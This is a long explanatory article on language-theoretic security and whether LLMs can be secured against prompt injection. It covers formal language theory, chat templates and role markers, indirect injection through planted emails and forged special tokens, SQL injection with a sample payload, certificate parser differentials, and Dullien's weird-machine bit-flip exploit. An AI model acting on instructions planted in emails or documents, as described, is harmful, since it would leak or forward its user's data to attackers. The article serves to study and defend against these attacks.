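# Instruction-following as an attack surface: the language-theoretic security argument and the evidence

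## Background: formal languages, instruction-following models and prompt injection

Language-theoretic security (LangSec) is an approach to computer security that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, and input checking as recognition of that language. Its adherents hold that nobody can secure a program in practice once its input language, the set of inputs it accepts and acts on, becomes too powerful. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accepts any text, and its developers have trained it to carry out tasks stated in ordinary language. Attackers exploit that training through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and a model that should only have read the text acts on it. An LLM therefore looks like an extreme case of the problem LangSec describes. Judging whether it is one requires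 some knowledge of formal language theory and of how applications pass text to a model.

### Formal languages and decidability

A formal language is any set of strings, where a string is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet (Fitch and Friederici, 2012, *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*). For example, a language over the letters a to z could include "cat" and exclude "katze". A small language can be defined by listing its strings, but no list can contain every sentence of English, because putting "Mary thinks that" in front of any sentence makes a longer one. An infinite language needs a grammar, which is a finite set of rules that generates its strings.

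A formal grammar defines which strings belong to a language without assigning them meanings. A grammar that accepts "forward the invoice" does not determine whether someone is giving an order, quoting one or practising their English.

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into four classes, now known as the Chomsky hierarchy. Each class corresponds to a type of abstract machine that can recognize its languages, meaning that for each language some machine of that type accepts exactly the strings in it. The types of machine differ in their memory.

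| Class of language | Example | Machine | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Dates in a fixed format, such as 2026-12-05 | Finite-state automaton | Only its current state, out of a fixed number |
| Context-free | Brackets nested to any depth, such as (()()) | Pushdown automaton | A stack, of which only the top item is readable |
| Context-sensitive | Some a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, such as aabbcc | Linear-bounded automaton | A tape limited to a fixed multiple of the input's length |
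| Recursively enumerable | The text of every program that eventually stops | Turing machine | An unlimited tape |

A finite-state automaton can check the format of a date by moving to a new state at each character, through four digits, then a hyphen, and so on. It can't check whether brackets nested to any depth are balanced, because it has a fixed number of states. If an automaton with ten states is given eleven separate inputs, made of one to eleven opening brackets, at least two of them must leave it in the same state. From there it treats any closing brackets identically, so it gets at least one of the two cases wrong. A stack solves this problem because the machine can add an item for each opening bracket and remove one for each closing bracket. But one stack isn't enough to check that a run of a's, a run of b's and a run of c's all have the same length, since matching the b's against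 the a's uses up the record of how many a's there were. A machine with a tape it can reread can make that check.

Each class in the table contains all the classes above it. The hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of pattern they contain, not by their size. Fitch and Friederici point out that the Manhattan phone book is a regular language because it is finite. Most researchers place human languages, considered only by their form, slightly beyond the context-free class. Practical methods exist for parsing regular and context-free languages, but no comparable general method exists for the context-sensitive languages beyond them. LangSec uses the hierarchy to grade how hard an input format is to check.

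A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. Membership is decidable for every language in the table's first three classes, but not for the set of programs that eventually stop. Deciding whether a program stops is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing published the essential result in 1937. Suppose a program H could read any program and always determine correctly whether it will stop. A programmer could then write a program G that runs H on G's own text and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "loops". H is wrong about G either way, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. These results rule out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove that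 a particular program stops, or use a programming language so restricted that every program in it does. With finite memory, the halting problem is decidable in principle, because the machine must either stop or return to an earlier configuration. But a memory of a million bits has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 configurations, far too many to check.

### How text reaches a model

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts that goes back to 2022, often explains the subject with an imaginary email assistant called Marvin. Suppose Alice uses a similar assistant, which reads her incoming mail and can search her mailbox, reply to messages and forward them. It receives three kinds of text: standing instructions from its developer, requests from Alice, and the emails themselves, which anyone can send her. The model should follow orders from the developer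 and Alice, whose words are trusted text, but should only read the emails, which are untrusted text.

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the software represents each one as an integer, so the model's whole input is a list of integers. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end of the list and repeats. A model trained only to predict the next token will continue any text it receives. Developers make it follow instructions by training it further on conversations in which one party makes a request and the other gives a helpful answer.

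Applications mark who is speaking by arranging the text with a chat template, which *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) describes as a fixed scheme for combining the system's instructions, the conversation, markers that label each speaker's role, and delimiters between the parts. Many models use special tokens for the markers, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as vocabulary entries reserved for structure. When Alice asks for a summary of her mail, the sequence is roughly a developer marker and the standing instructions, then a user marker and her request, then a tool marker and the text of the emails.

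The roles are also ranked. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, places system messages from OpenAI above the developer's messages, and the developer's above the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to them. But the model has to learn this ranking in training, and nothing in its architecture stops a token under a tool marker from influencing its next action.

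Experiments suggest that the habit is weaker than the template implies. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from a model's internal activations. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning passages scored an average of 85% as "own reasoning" with their original markers, 83% without any markers, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text. The passages' style therefore affected the score more than their labels did. These figures come from one conversation in one model, though the researchers found the same pattern in other models and for other roles.

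An attacker can also forge the markers by typing them in an email, because some software converts the characters that spell a role marker into the genuine reserved token. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) compares prompts with identical text that differ only in whether the forged markers keep their reserved numbers, and attributes much of the attack's effectiveness to those numbers. In an earlier test on a single model, Qwen3-8B, breaking the markers into single characters only lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call from 100.00% to 99.99%. The standard remedy is to re-encode forged markers as ordinary characters, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* counts 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and in 33 of them the remedy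 misses the tokens that carry tool output. Those gaps look fixable, but re-encoding does not help against an email that sounds like Alice and contains no markers.

A model acts on the world through tool calls, which are also text. The application lists the available tools in the prompt, with a description of each and the format for using it. To forward a message, the model generates text that names the forwarding tool, the message and the recipient. The application reads that text, runs the corresponding code, appends the result to the sequence under a tool marker and runs the model again. This repeats until the model signals the end of its turn. Ordinary software, not the model, sends the message, and a developer can program that software to refuse.

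### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on websites that paste visitors' input directly into database queries written in SQL. A visitor who types a quotation mark in the right place can end the data field early, and the database then runs the rest of the entry as a command. Willison's early example for LLMs was a translation app whose developer had instructed the model to translate the following text into French. When a user entered a request to render the text as pirate talk instead, the app produced pirate talk.

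People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, which Willison (2024) objected to. On his account, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get it to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. If an email hijacks Alice's assistant, for example, she may never find out. The categories overlap at the edges, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text imitates a role of higher rank.

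Greshake and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, the version that threatens Alice, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can remotely control an application that retrieves outside material by writing something it is likely to retrieve, and they compared processing such material to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. Text on a web page that was invisible to the human reader could steer the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar. They also described email as one of the delivery routes, and warned that an injected message could spread as a worm if an assistant that both reads and sends mail passed it on to the next victim.

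An assistant sometimes has to follow instructions in an email to do what its user asks. Suppose Alice types, "Do what Bob asks in his email." Her colleague Bob has asked for the March invoice to be sent to the firm's accountant, whose address he gives. To obey Alice, the assistant must search for the invoice and forward it to that address. OpenAI's rules allow this because Alice has delegated authority to Bob's message.

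On another day, Alice asks the assistant only for a summary of her new mail. One message, from somebody who signs as a supplier, thanks her for the last order, mentions that the billing department has moved, and asks for copies of the last three invoices at the new address so that the records match. In Willison's more blatant example, an email tells Marvin to search for "password reset", forward the results to the attacker and delete the evidence. A filter might catch that email, but the supplier's looks like ordinary office mail. It is still an attack if the assistant forwards the invoices, because Alice never authorized the assistant to act on the supplier's requests. Bob's request and the supplier's could be worded identically, and the difference would then lie in Alice's instruction, which is in neither email.

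People make this mistake too. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, recounts how a chief executive forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the note "please handle this". The executive wanted the email assessed, but the secretary took the note as an order to do what the email demanded. Vague requests make the same confusion more likely in software. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, whom Willison quotes, has advised users of the company's browser agent that "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed" is riskier than a narrow task such as filling a shopping cart.

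Parameterized queries reliably prevent SQL injection because the developer sends the command separately from the visitor's input, and the database never interprets the input as a command. CERT.at has seen no equivalent for LLMs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025) explains that this is because a model does not handle data and instructions separately and only predicts the next token. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which an attacker gets a program to misuse its privileges on the attacker's behalf.

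### What "unsecurable" can mean

People who call LLMs unsecurable may be making any of three claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

The mildest claim is that the model alone offers no perfect guarantee, because nobody can show that it will never follow an order in untrusted text, however the order is worded. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterized queries eliminate SQL injection. But most useful software has no perfect guarantee, and neither do human secretaries, so this alone is no reason to keep an assistant away from Alice's mail.

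A more serious objection is that attacks on models succeed too often in practice for the work people want to give them. The tolerable rate depends on how much harm a successful attack does and how many attempts an attacker gets. If 1% of malicious emails work and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance. To keep the risk from 1,000 emails below 1%, the success rate per email would have to be about one in 100,000. This is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and defenders can spot and block a campaign, so the true risk could be higher or lower. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

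The strongest claim is that no system that includes the model can be secure, whatever permissions, checks and ordinary code its developers put around it. This conflicts with David C's advice to limit what the system can do with safeguards outside the model, on the assumption that some attacks will get through. If Alice's forwarding tool refused every address outside her firm, a misled model could not use it to send her invoices to a stranger, but it also could not do what Bob asks if the accountant works elsewhere. NeurIPS's *Foundations of Language Model Security*, the outline of a 2026 workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, describes the same tradeoff more generally: a few designs achieve provable security in specific settings, but the guarantees tend to make the system less useful, and it is unclear whether better designs could avoid that loss. An application that threw away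 everything its model generated would be immune to injection, so the claim is only interesting if it means that no system can do useful work with the model and still be secure.

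## The LangSec argument and the cases behind it

LangSec began with the claim that some systems are insecure because of the inputs their designers chose to accept, and that more careful programming and testing will not make them secure. This claim was about ordinary software, but it is as strong as any that people now make about LLMs. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued for it in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* in December 2011, using network protocols, website certificates and database queries as examples.

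### From inputs to insecurity

The argument has seven steps.

1. Inputs drive computation. What a program does depends on what it receives, and LangSec (2026), the field's annual workshop, accordingly describes any software that processes inputs as an interpreter and the inputs as its programs.
2. An attacker exploits a system by sending crafted input that causes computation its designers did not expect. The collection of bugs and features that carries out this computation is known as a weird machine.
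3. A system's security therefore depends on which computations can occur in it under all possible inputs, not only the usual ones.
4. To exclude the unexpected computations, the system needs a recognizer, which decides whether an input belongs to the input language before any other code acts on it.
5. The input language determines how hard that decision is. For some languages it is as hard as the halting problem, so no general algorithm can make it.
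6. Programmers who face such a language still write checks, but those checks are unlikely to enforce everything that the rest of the code assumes about its input. Testing will not reveal all the gaps, and attackers use the ones that remain.
7. So if nobody can simply parse a system's valid or expected inputs, the system "cannot in practice be made secure".

The undecidability of the halting problem is a mathematical result, but the claim that programmers' checks will fall short is an observation about programmers and needs evidence. The argument also depends on the word "valid", which Sassaman and colleagues apply only to input that fits the grammar and then causes a permitted change in the program's state. A request to withdraw money from a closed account, for instance, could fit the grammar but ask for a change that isn't permitted. They claim that a perfect parser would give attackers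 much less to work with, not that it would make a system unexploitable.

### Minimal power and equivalent parsers

Sassaman and colleagues draw two design principles from the argument. The first, minimal computational power, is that designers should treat computing power as a privilege, like access to a file, and grant it sparingly. A format that doesn't need nested structures should not allow them, and a parser should be no more powerful than its format requires. Otherwise an attacker who subverts the parser gains power that the system never needed. They approve of JSON, a text format for nested data, because its grammar is context-free, but regret that HTML5, unlike HTML4, is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation.

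The principle of parser equivalence holds that if one component of a system checks a message and another acts on it, both must interpret it the same way. Designers should therefore keep formats simple enough for an algorithm to determine whether two grammars define the same language. Such algorithms exist for regular languages and for deterministic context-free languages, which a pushdown automaton can recognize with at most one possible move at each step. No algorithm can do this for context-free languages in general.

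Two parsers can accept the same strings and still extract different contents from them. In *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a paper for the 2026 workshop, Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith therefore also consider structural equivalence, which requires both grammars to break each string into the same parts. An algorithm can decide structural equivalence for all context-free grammars, but no algorithm can decide for all of them whether two grammars accept the same strings.

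The equivalence principle is also an argument against protecting a weak program with a security scanner. The scanner has to interpret each input exactly as the program will, or an attacker can craft an input that looks harmless to the scanner but harms the program. The technical report *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that adding a scanner only replaces one undecidable problem, validating the input, with another, proving that two parsers agree.

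Both principles conflict with Postel's law, one of the internet's founding maxims. In the specification of TCP, a basic internet protocol, Jon Postel advised programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Sassaman and colleagues credit this advice with enabling independently written programs to communicate. But it doesn't specify how to interpret a malformed message, so developers repair the same message in different ways and their parsers diverge.

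In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues blame this tolerance for making PDF and Flash files the leading routes of attack. Because the viewers repair broken files automatically, an outside scanner can't tell a harmless defect from a malicious one. They recommend that programs reject invalid input. If a faulty program is too common to ignore, they recommend adding its quirks to the specification rather than leaving each developer to decide how to handle them.

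### X.509 certificates: one name, three readings

A browser uses an X.509 certificate to check that a site claiming to belong to a bank really does. To get one, the site's owner sends a request to a certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust. The request contains an encryption key and a Common Name, which is the site's name. The authority checks that the applicant controls that site, often by emailing the domain's registered contacts, then signs a certificate linking the key to the name. When a user visits the site, the browser compares the Common Name with the site's address. This process depends on the authority and the browser extracting the same name from the same bytes.

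Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, showed that software libraries could read different names from the same certificate request. A request can contain more than one Common Name, and the libraries had different rules for choosing among them. One example listed four in this order: badguy.com, bank.com, bank2.com and an asterisk, a wildcard that matches any name.

| Software | Common Names it uses | Result |
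|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, as developers commonly call it | The first | badguy.com |
| Internet Explorer | All of them | badguy.com, bank.com and bank2.com |
| Firefox | The last | Every site |

Suppose the attacker owns badguy.com. An authority that uses OpenSSL in the common way checks only that name, finds nothing wrong and signs the certificate. The attacker can then impersonate either bank to Internet Explorer users and any site to Firefox users. The request also had to list the banks by name because Internet Explorer refused such broad wildcards.

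OpenSSL's documentation explained how to retrieve every Common Name, but a simpler function returned only the first. Kaminsky and colleagues found developers using the simpler function in many open-source projects, including the download tool Wget. Outside the documentation, they found no code that used OpenSSL to retrieve them all.

Another of their attacks used a null byte, a character whose value is zero. An attacker who owned badguy.com could request a certificate for a name made of "bank.com", a null byte and ".badguy.com". The authority's software read the entire name and treated it as a subdomain of badguy.com, but the libraries behind both browsers stopped at the null byte and read "bank.com". Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, observe that each component in such cases may look free of bugs, which makes the problem hard to find by inspecting them separately.

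Sassaman and colleagues trace these failures to ASN.1, the notation that defines the structure of certificates. ASN.1 requires a context-sensitive parser, and its specification is hard to convert into one automatically, so developers wrote their parsers by hand. That helps to explain why there were so many discrepancies, but the disagreement over multiple names has little to do with the Chomsky hierarchy. Whether to use the first name, the last or all of them depends on what the list means, and the same question arises in much simpler formats. Lucas and colleagues class web addresses as a regular language, for example, yet servers differ over which value to use when an address gives the same parameter twice. A clear rule that everyone followed would settle both cases without making either format simpler.

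### SQL injection: a small language for one form

In SQL injection the trouble is that the database accepts far more than the application's developer meant to allow. Hansen and Patterson (2005), in *Guns and Butter*, work through a login form. Suppose a visitor has entered "root", the administrator's username, and the application pastes whatever is in the password field between the last two quotation marks of this query:

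`select rights from table where username = 'root' and password = ''`

An attacker types `' or '1' = '1` as the password, and the query becomes:

`select rights from table where username = 'root' and password = '' or '1' = '1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true, and the attacker gets the administrator's rights without knowing the password.

The usual defence was to filter the field with regular expressions, patterns that describe regular languages. A filter that bans quotation marks stops this attack but also rejects any legitimate password that contains one. A filter that bans only suspicious combinations, such as a quotation mark followed by "or", misses variants its author did not think of. Hansen and Patterson objected to both approaches, whether developers favoured safety or convenience, because the filters examined only the field, although its contents could change the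 structure of the whole query. Regular expressions were also too weak to describe SQL, which allows brackets nested to any depth.

Checking the finished query with an ordinary SQL parser would not help, because the attacker's query is valid SQL. Hansen and Patterson instead define a much smaller language, which for this form contains only queries of the following shape:

`select rights from table where username = 'TEXT' and password = 'TEXT'`

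TEXT stands for characters that contain no SQL keywords or other syntax. The application assembles the query as before, but a parser for the small language checks it before it reaches the database. If the visitor's password is "swordfish", the whole query matches, and the parser passes it to the database. With the attacker's entry, the query should end at the quotation mark that closes the empty password, but the parser finds "or" after it and rejects the query.

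The small language in this example is regular, since it consists of fixed words around two stretches of plain text. A regular expression applied to the whole query could recognize it, so the example does not show that the defender needs a stronger automaton. The defence works because the developer has specified which queries are legitimate and checks the complete query against that specification. A stronger automaton becomes necessary when the legitimate queries contain nested conditions. The technical report identifies four places in the grammar of the PostgreSQL database where such nesting occurs, although some researchers had assumed that finite-state approximations would be accurate enough in practice.

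Writing a small language by hand for every query would be tedious. The technical report describes Dejector, a tool that starts from a set of queries known to be good and the database's full grammar. It deletes every grammar rule that those queries don't need and passes the rest to a parser generator, a program that turns a grammar into a parser. Dejector uses PostgreSQL's own grammar and code for dividing text into symbols, so that the checker and the database parse each query the same way. But each version of the tool works with only one revision of the database's parser.

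Sassaman and colleagues say the approach offers "complete security" from SQL injection. Hansen and Patterson were more cautious. They warned that someone still has to define the small language correctly, and that no algorithm can confirm in general that the language meets the developer's security expectations. They also did not consider the method practical for Turing-complete inputs.

### Seven patterns of error

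Momot and colleagues sort the mistakes behind such attacks into seven patterns.

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | Developers scatter checks through the code that processes the input | A Rails developer forgot to filter dots out of file paths, so attackers could reach other directories |
| Non-minimalist input handling | The input-handling code has more power than the task requires | The search engine Elasticsearch accepted scripts in a general-purpose language, and attackers used them to run their own code |
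| Overly complex input language | The format goes beyond deterministic context-free | Instructions in an image file could move Adobe Reader's drawing position outside the picture and overwrite other memory |
| Differing interpretations | Two components read one input differently | Android's signature checker and its installer disagreed about a package's contents, so the installer could install files that the checker had not verified |
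| Incomplete specification | The standard leaves cases open | An obsolete way of setting up encryption sent part of the key in the clear, and the standard said little about when to permit this |
| Overloaded field | One field serves two purposes | In NTP, which synchronizes clocks, the field that identified a key could also mean "no authentication required", and attackers could set it |
| Permissive processing | The program tries to use invalid input | In the Heartbleed bug, OpenSSL answered requests that claimed to contain more data than they did, and sent back whatever was next in its memory |

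Shotgun parsing is dangerous because a program may act on the first part of an input before it detects that a later part is invalid. For example, if a payroll program makes each payment as it reads the list and the fifth entry is malformed, four payments have already gone out. Checking the whole list before paying anyone prevents this.

To assess how much these patterns matter, Momot and colleagues examined the 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities added to the public CVE catalogue between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that a design without the seven patterns would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing, 11 to the processing of invalid input, and none to an overly complex input language. These are the judgements of LangSec's own proponents about a single library. Still, they give much stronger support to the advice to specify a format and check input against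 it before acting than to the idea that powerful input languages are the main cause of insecurity.

Simple parsers can also have serious bugs. The web server Nginx parsed requests with a hand-written finite-state automaton, the weakest machine in the Chomsky hierarchy. Researchers took over ten years to find an error in how it handled the lengths of message chunks, although they had thoroughly understood a very similar bug in the Apache server in 2002. Momot and colleagues blame the layout of the code, which mixed the states for every part of the grammar in 57 branching statements that auditors could not follow. They recommend building parsers with tools that keep the code close to the grammar.

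Many developers share machine-learning models using pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. Pickle has no official specification, only three official implementations. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026), a paper at that year's workshop, describes a program that generates random valid pickle files, runs each one through all three implementations, and compares the errors they raise and the contents of their internal storage. The program found 14 discrepancies. Four could let a malicious file past security scanners like those on Hugging Face, because such scanners inspect a file with one implementation and the user's computer loads it with another. Python's maintainers have released six fixes so far.

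### Valid syntax, unknown effects

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python executes in order, without branches. That makes it fairly simple to parse, but the instructions can call arbitrary code, so a well-formed file can still take over the computer that loads it. The LangSec argument tends to conflate whether an input fits its grammar with what the program will do with it.

Checking whether a program is well-formed is usually easy, even in a Turing-complete language. Python, for example, rejects a program with a missing bracket before running any of it. The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern what the program will do, such as whether it will ever delete a file. Lucas and colleagues apply this distinction to PDF files, which can contain JavaScript. Checking a script's syntax is tractable, but if a PDF is valid only when its scripts run without error, validity is undecidable.

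Sassaman and colleagues overlook this distinction when they discuss SQL. They write that SQL was context-free until recursive queries made it Turing-complete, and that recognizing it is therefore undecidable. Yet they note in their technical report that PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all parse SQL with deterministic context-free grammars. A database can always check whether a recursive query is grammatical, but no general method can determine whether running it would ever finish.

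They also state that Turing-recognizable languages are undecidable, which is not true in general. A language is Turing-recognizable if some machine outputs "yes" for exactly the strings in it, even if the machine runs forever on some other strings. As Lucas and colleagues explain, the decidable languages are a proper subset of the recognizable ones, so a language such as the set of correctly formatted dates is both recognizable and decidable.

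A narrower version of the argument still holds. Sassaman and colleagues defined an input's validity partly by its effect on the program's state, and no general algorithm can check that effect when the input is itself a program. Momot and colleagues more clearly separate excessive power in what inputs mean from complex syntax. They cite The DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's designers had deliberately made its contract language Turing-complete, and in 2016 an attacker exploited recursion to steal a large part of the fund.

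Making a language slightly weaker than Turing-complete would not necessarily help. Momot and colleagues also describe an attack through the small programs inside TrueType fonts. These programs are Turing-complete, but they note that the attack needed only a linear-bounded automaton. Questions about such a machine are decidable in principle, but often impractical to answer.

Undecidability rules out a checker that accepts every safe input and rejects every unsafe one, but a defender can still build a checker that accepts only what it can show to be safe. The small language for the login form works this way, as would a mail server that refused every PDF containing a script. Such a checker rejects some harmless inputs, and how much that matters depends on what people need the system to do.

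The Chomsky hierarchy is an imperfect guide to difficulty even for syntax. Many formats begin a block of data with a number giving its length, which a context-free grammar can't express in general. Lucas and colleagues therefore place PNG images, ZIP archives, internet packets and ASN.1 outside the context-free class. But they also describe a class of languages designed around length fields. It includes ASN.1, and a program can recognize any language in it in time proportional to the length of the input. A strict rule against anything beyond context-free would forbid much of what the internet runs on, partly because of length fields, which a program can handle efficiently.

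Bratus, who co-wrote the 2011 article, later explained the danger of complex parsers while relying less on undecidability. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), he compares programmers with other engineers, who design for known conditions, such as a range of wind speeds for a bridge. A parser has to withstand every possible input, and nobody can search or simulate them all, so it is safe only if the programmer can correctly predict its behaviour on every one. Bratus calls pushdown automata a "sweet spot" because mathematical and computing tools exist for reasoning about them automatically. On this account, a more complex parser is dangerous because its author probably can't foresee everything it will do, and better tools for proving things about programs would make more complex parsers safe to use.

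## What a weird machine is: definition and worked example

LangSec explains attacks in terms of the weird machine, the unintended computer that an attacker programs with crafted inputs. For years its proponents used the term loosely and explained it through examples. Thomas Dullien's 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* defined it precisely. The paper applies the definition to two versions of a small program and proves that an attacker who can corrupt one bit of memory defeats one version but gains almost nothing against the other.

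### Where the term came from

*What are Weird Machines?*, a reading list hosted by Dartmouth College, traces the term to a 2009 talk. Bratus's *Hacking & Computer Science*, the slides from a shortened 2010 version of the talk, sums up the idea as "One intended machine, endless weird machines".

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) explains how hackers arrived at the idea of a weird machine. In the 1990s, a typical attack overflowed a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory, to insert the attacker's own machine code and run it. When defenders stopped programs from running code in those parts of memory, attackers began reusing code already in the target. By 2000, they were chaining many pieces of that code, using crafted data to determine which piece ran next.

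Bratus and colleagues call each reusable piece a weird instruction. One of their examples uses a memory allocator, the code that hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. The allocator keeps free blocks in a linked list, in which each block holds the addresses of its neighbours. An attacker who overflows one block can overwrite the addresses in the next block in memory. When the program later frees that block, the allocator updates the list as usual, which writes four bytes of the attacker's choice to a location of the attacker's choice. The attacker can use this write as an instruction and combine it with others.

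On this view, an exploit is a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation its designers thought impossible, because the exploit makes the target perform that computation. But the article doesn't specify exactly which of a program's states are unintended.

### Sane, transitory and weird states

Dullien starts with the intended machine, the abstract machine that the developer meant to build. He argues that nobody can define a flaw in a program without knowing what a flawless version would do. He models the intended machine as a finite-state automaton whose output depends on its current state and input. This model is enough because real computers have finite memory, although the number of states may be enormous.

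The intended machine isn't available as hardware, so the developer writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer emulate it. Each state of the intended machine corresponds to one or more states of the computer. If the intended machine holds a set of two items, for example, the computer could store them in either order. Dullien divides the computer's possible states into three kinds, illustrated here with a server that stores password-secret pairs.

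| Kind of state | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sane | Represents a state of the intended machine | Every stored pair has a different password |
| Transitory | Occurs partway through an intended change, and always leads to the intended result before any output, whatever the further input | The server has written a new password but not yet the secret beside it |
| Weird | Anything else | Two stored pairs have the same password |

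Programming errors are probably the most common cause of weird states. Hardware faults can also cause them, as with Rowhammer, a defect in memory chips that lets software flip bits it has no permission to change. The program usually can't detect that it is in a weird state, so it keeps applying the operations its developer wrote for sane states. These typically turn one weird state into another, and the attacker's inputs determine which operations run. The weird machine is the computing device that results when the intended machine's emulated transitions operate on weird states. It stops if the computer returns to a sane or transitory state.

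Software testers have adopted part of this vocabulary. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark for tools that search for bugs by generating large numbers of inputs, ignores bug data collected after a program enters a weird state, because the first bug can trigger or hide others.

Because many weird states are harmless, Dullien requires the specification to include security properties, which are statements about the intended machine's states, inputs and outputs that an attacker must not be able to make false. An attacker exploits the machine by choosing a suitable sane state, moving the machine from it into a weird state, and sending inputs that make the weird machine violate a security property. The exploit is the program made up of those inputs.

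### The password server

Dullien's server reads two 32-bit numbers at a time, a password and a secret. If the password is new, the server stores the pair, up to a limit of 5,000 pairs. If it already holds that password, it outputs the matching secret and deletes the pair. It outputs zero as an error message if either number is zero, or if a new pair arrives when memory is full.

The security property is that an attacker can't do better than guessing. Dullien makes this exact with a game in which the attacker commits to a strategy and exchanges some messages with the server. A defender then stores a random password and secret, and the attacker exchanges more messages. If the attacker sends *n* messages in total, the probability that the server ever outputs the defender's secret should be at most *n*/2³². For 10,000 messages, that is about one in 430,000.

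Dullien then lets the attacker pause the server once, at any moment after the defender has stored the pair, and flip any single bit of memory outside the first seven cells. Those cells stand for the processor's registers, which attackers can't normally corrupt. The attacker can't change the program's instructions either.

### How the linked-list version leaks the secret

One version of the server keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each record occupies three memory cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next record. A second list connects the free records, and the server keeps track of the first free record. The steps of the attack below use cell numbers that start from 0.

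1. The attacker stores three pairs, which fill cells 0 to 8.
2. The defender stores a pair in cells 9 to 11. The next free record begins at cell 12.
3. The attacker retrieves two of the three pairs, which frees the records at cells 3 and 6, and stores two new pairs in their place. The attack relies on the record at cell 3 now linking to the one at cell 6.
4. The attacker flips the last bit of that link, which changes it from 6 to 7.
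5. The attacker sends the number in cell 7 as a password. It is the secret from one of the attacker's own pairs, so the attacker knows it.
6. The attacker sends 12 as a password, and the server outputs the defender's secret.

The flip works because the server follows the altered link and reads the next record one cell too late:

| Cell | Contents | Correct reading | Reading after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
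| 6 | Attacker's password | Password | Not part of the record |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Secret | Password |
| 8 | Link | Link | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password | Link |
| 10 | Defender's secret | Secret | Not part of the record |

When the attacker sends the number in cell 7, the server finds a match and outputs the contents of cell 8. It then adds the supposed record to the free list by writing 12, the address of the first free record, into the cell it takes for the link. That cell held the defender's password, so the password for the defender's secret is now 12. The attacker can work out that number by counting the stored records.

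The server is in a sane state until the bit flips, and it executes its own instructions in order throughout. The attacker's last two messages are the exploit, a two-instruction program for the weird machine.

### Why the flat-array version does not

The other version keeps pairs side by side in 10,000 cells. To store a pair, it scans for the first slot whose password is zero. To retrieve a secret, it scans for the password. This is slower, but no cell holds the address of another.

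Dullien's proof covers the possible effects of a bit flip on a stored pair. In each case, an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same outputs by sending extra messages.

| Effect of the flip | State | How to imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a password | Sane | Retrieve the secret and store it under the changed password |
| Changes a secret | Sane | Retrieve the secret and store the changed one |
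| Turns a password into zero, so the slot counts as empty | Sane | Retrieve the secret, which also empties the slot |
| Makes two passwords the same | Weird | Keep one pair under an unused password until the other is gone |
| Turns a secret into zero | Weird | Send an invalid message, because the server outputs zero for errors too |

Some of these imitations require the attacker to know the pair's password. The attacker doesn't know the password if the pair is the defender's, but in that case the flip doesn't help, because changing one bit of an unknown random password gives another unknown password. Flips in empty slots don't help the attacker either. Dullien (2016), in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, the slides of an earlier talk, notes that the server either outputs a zero or overwrites the altered cell, and then returns to a sane state.

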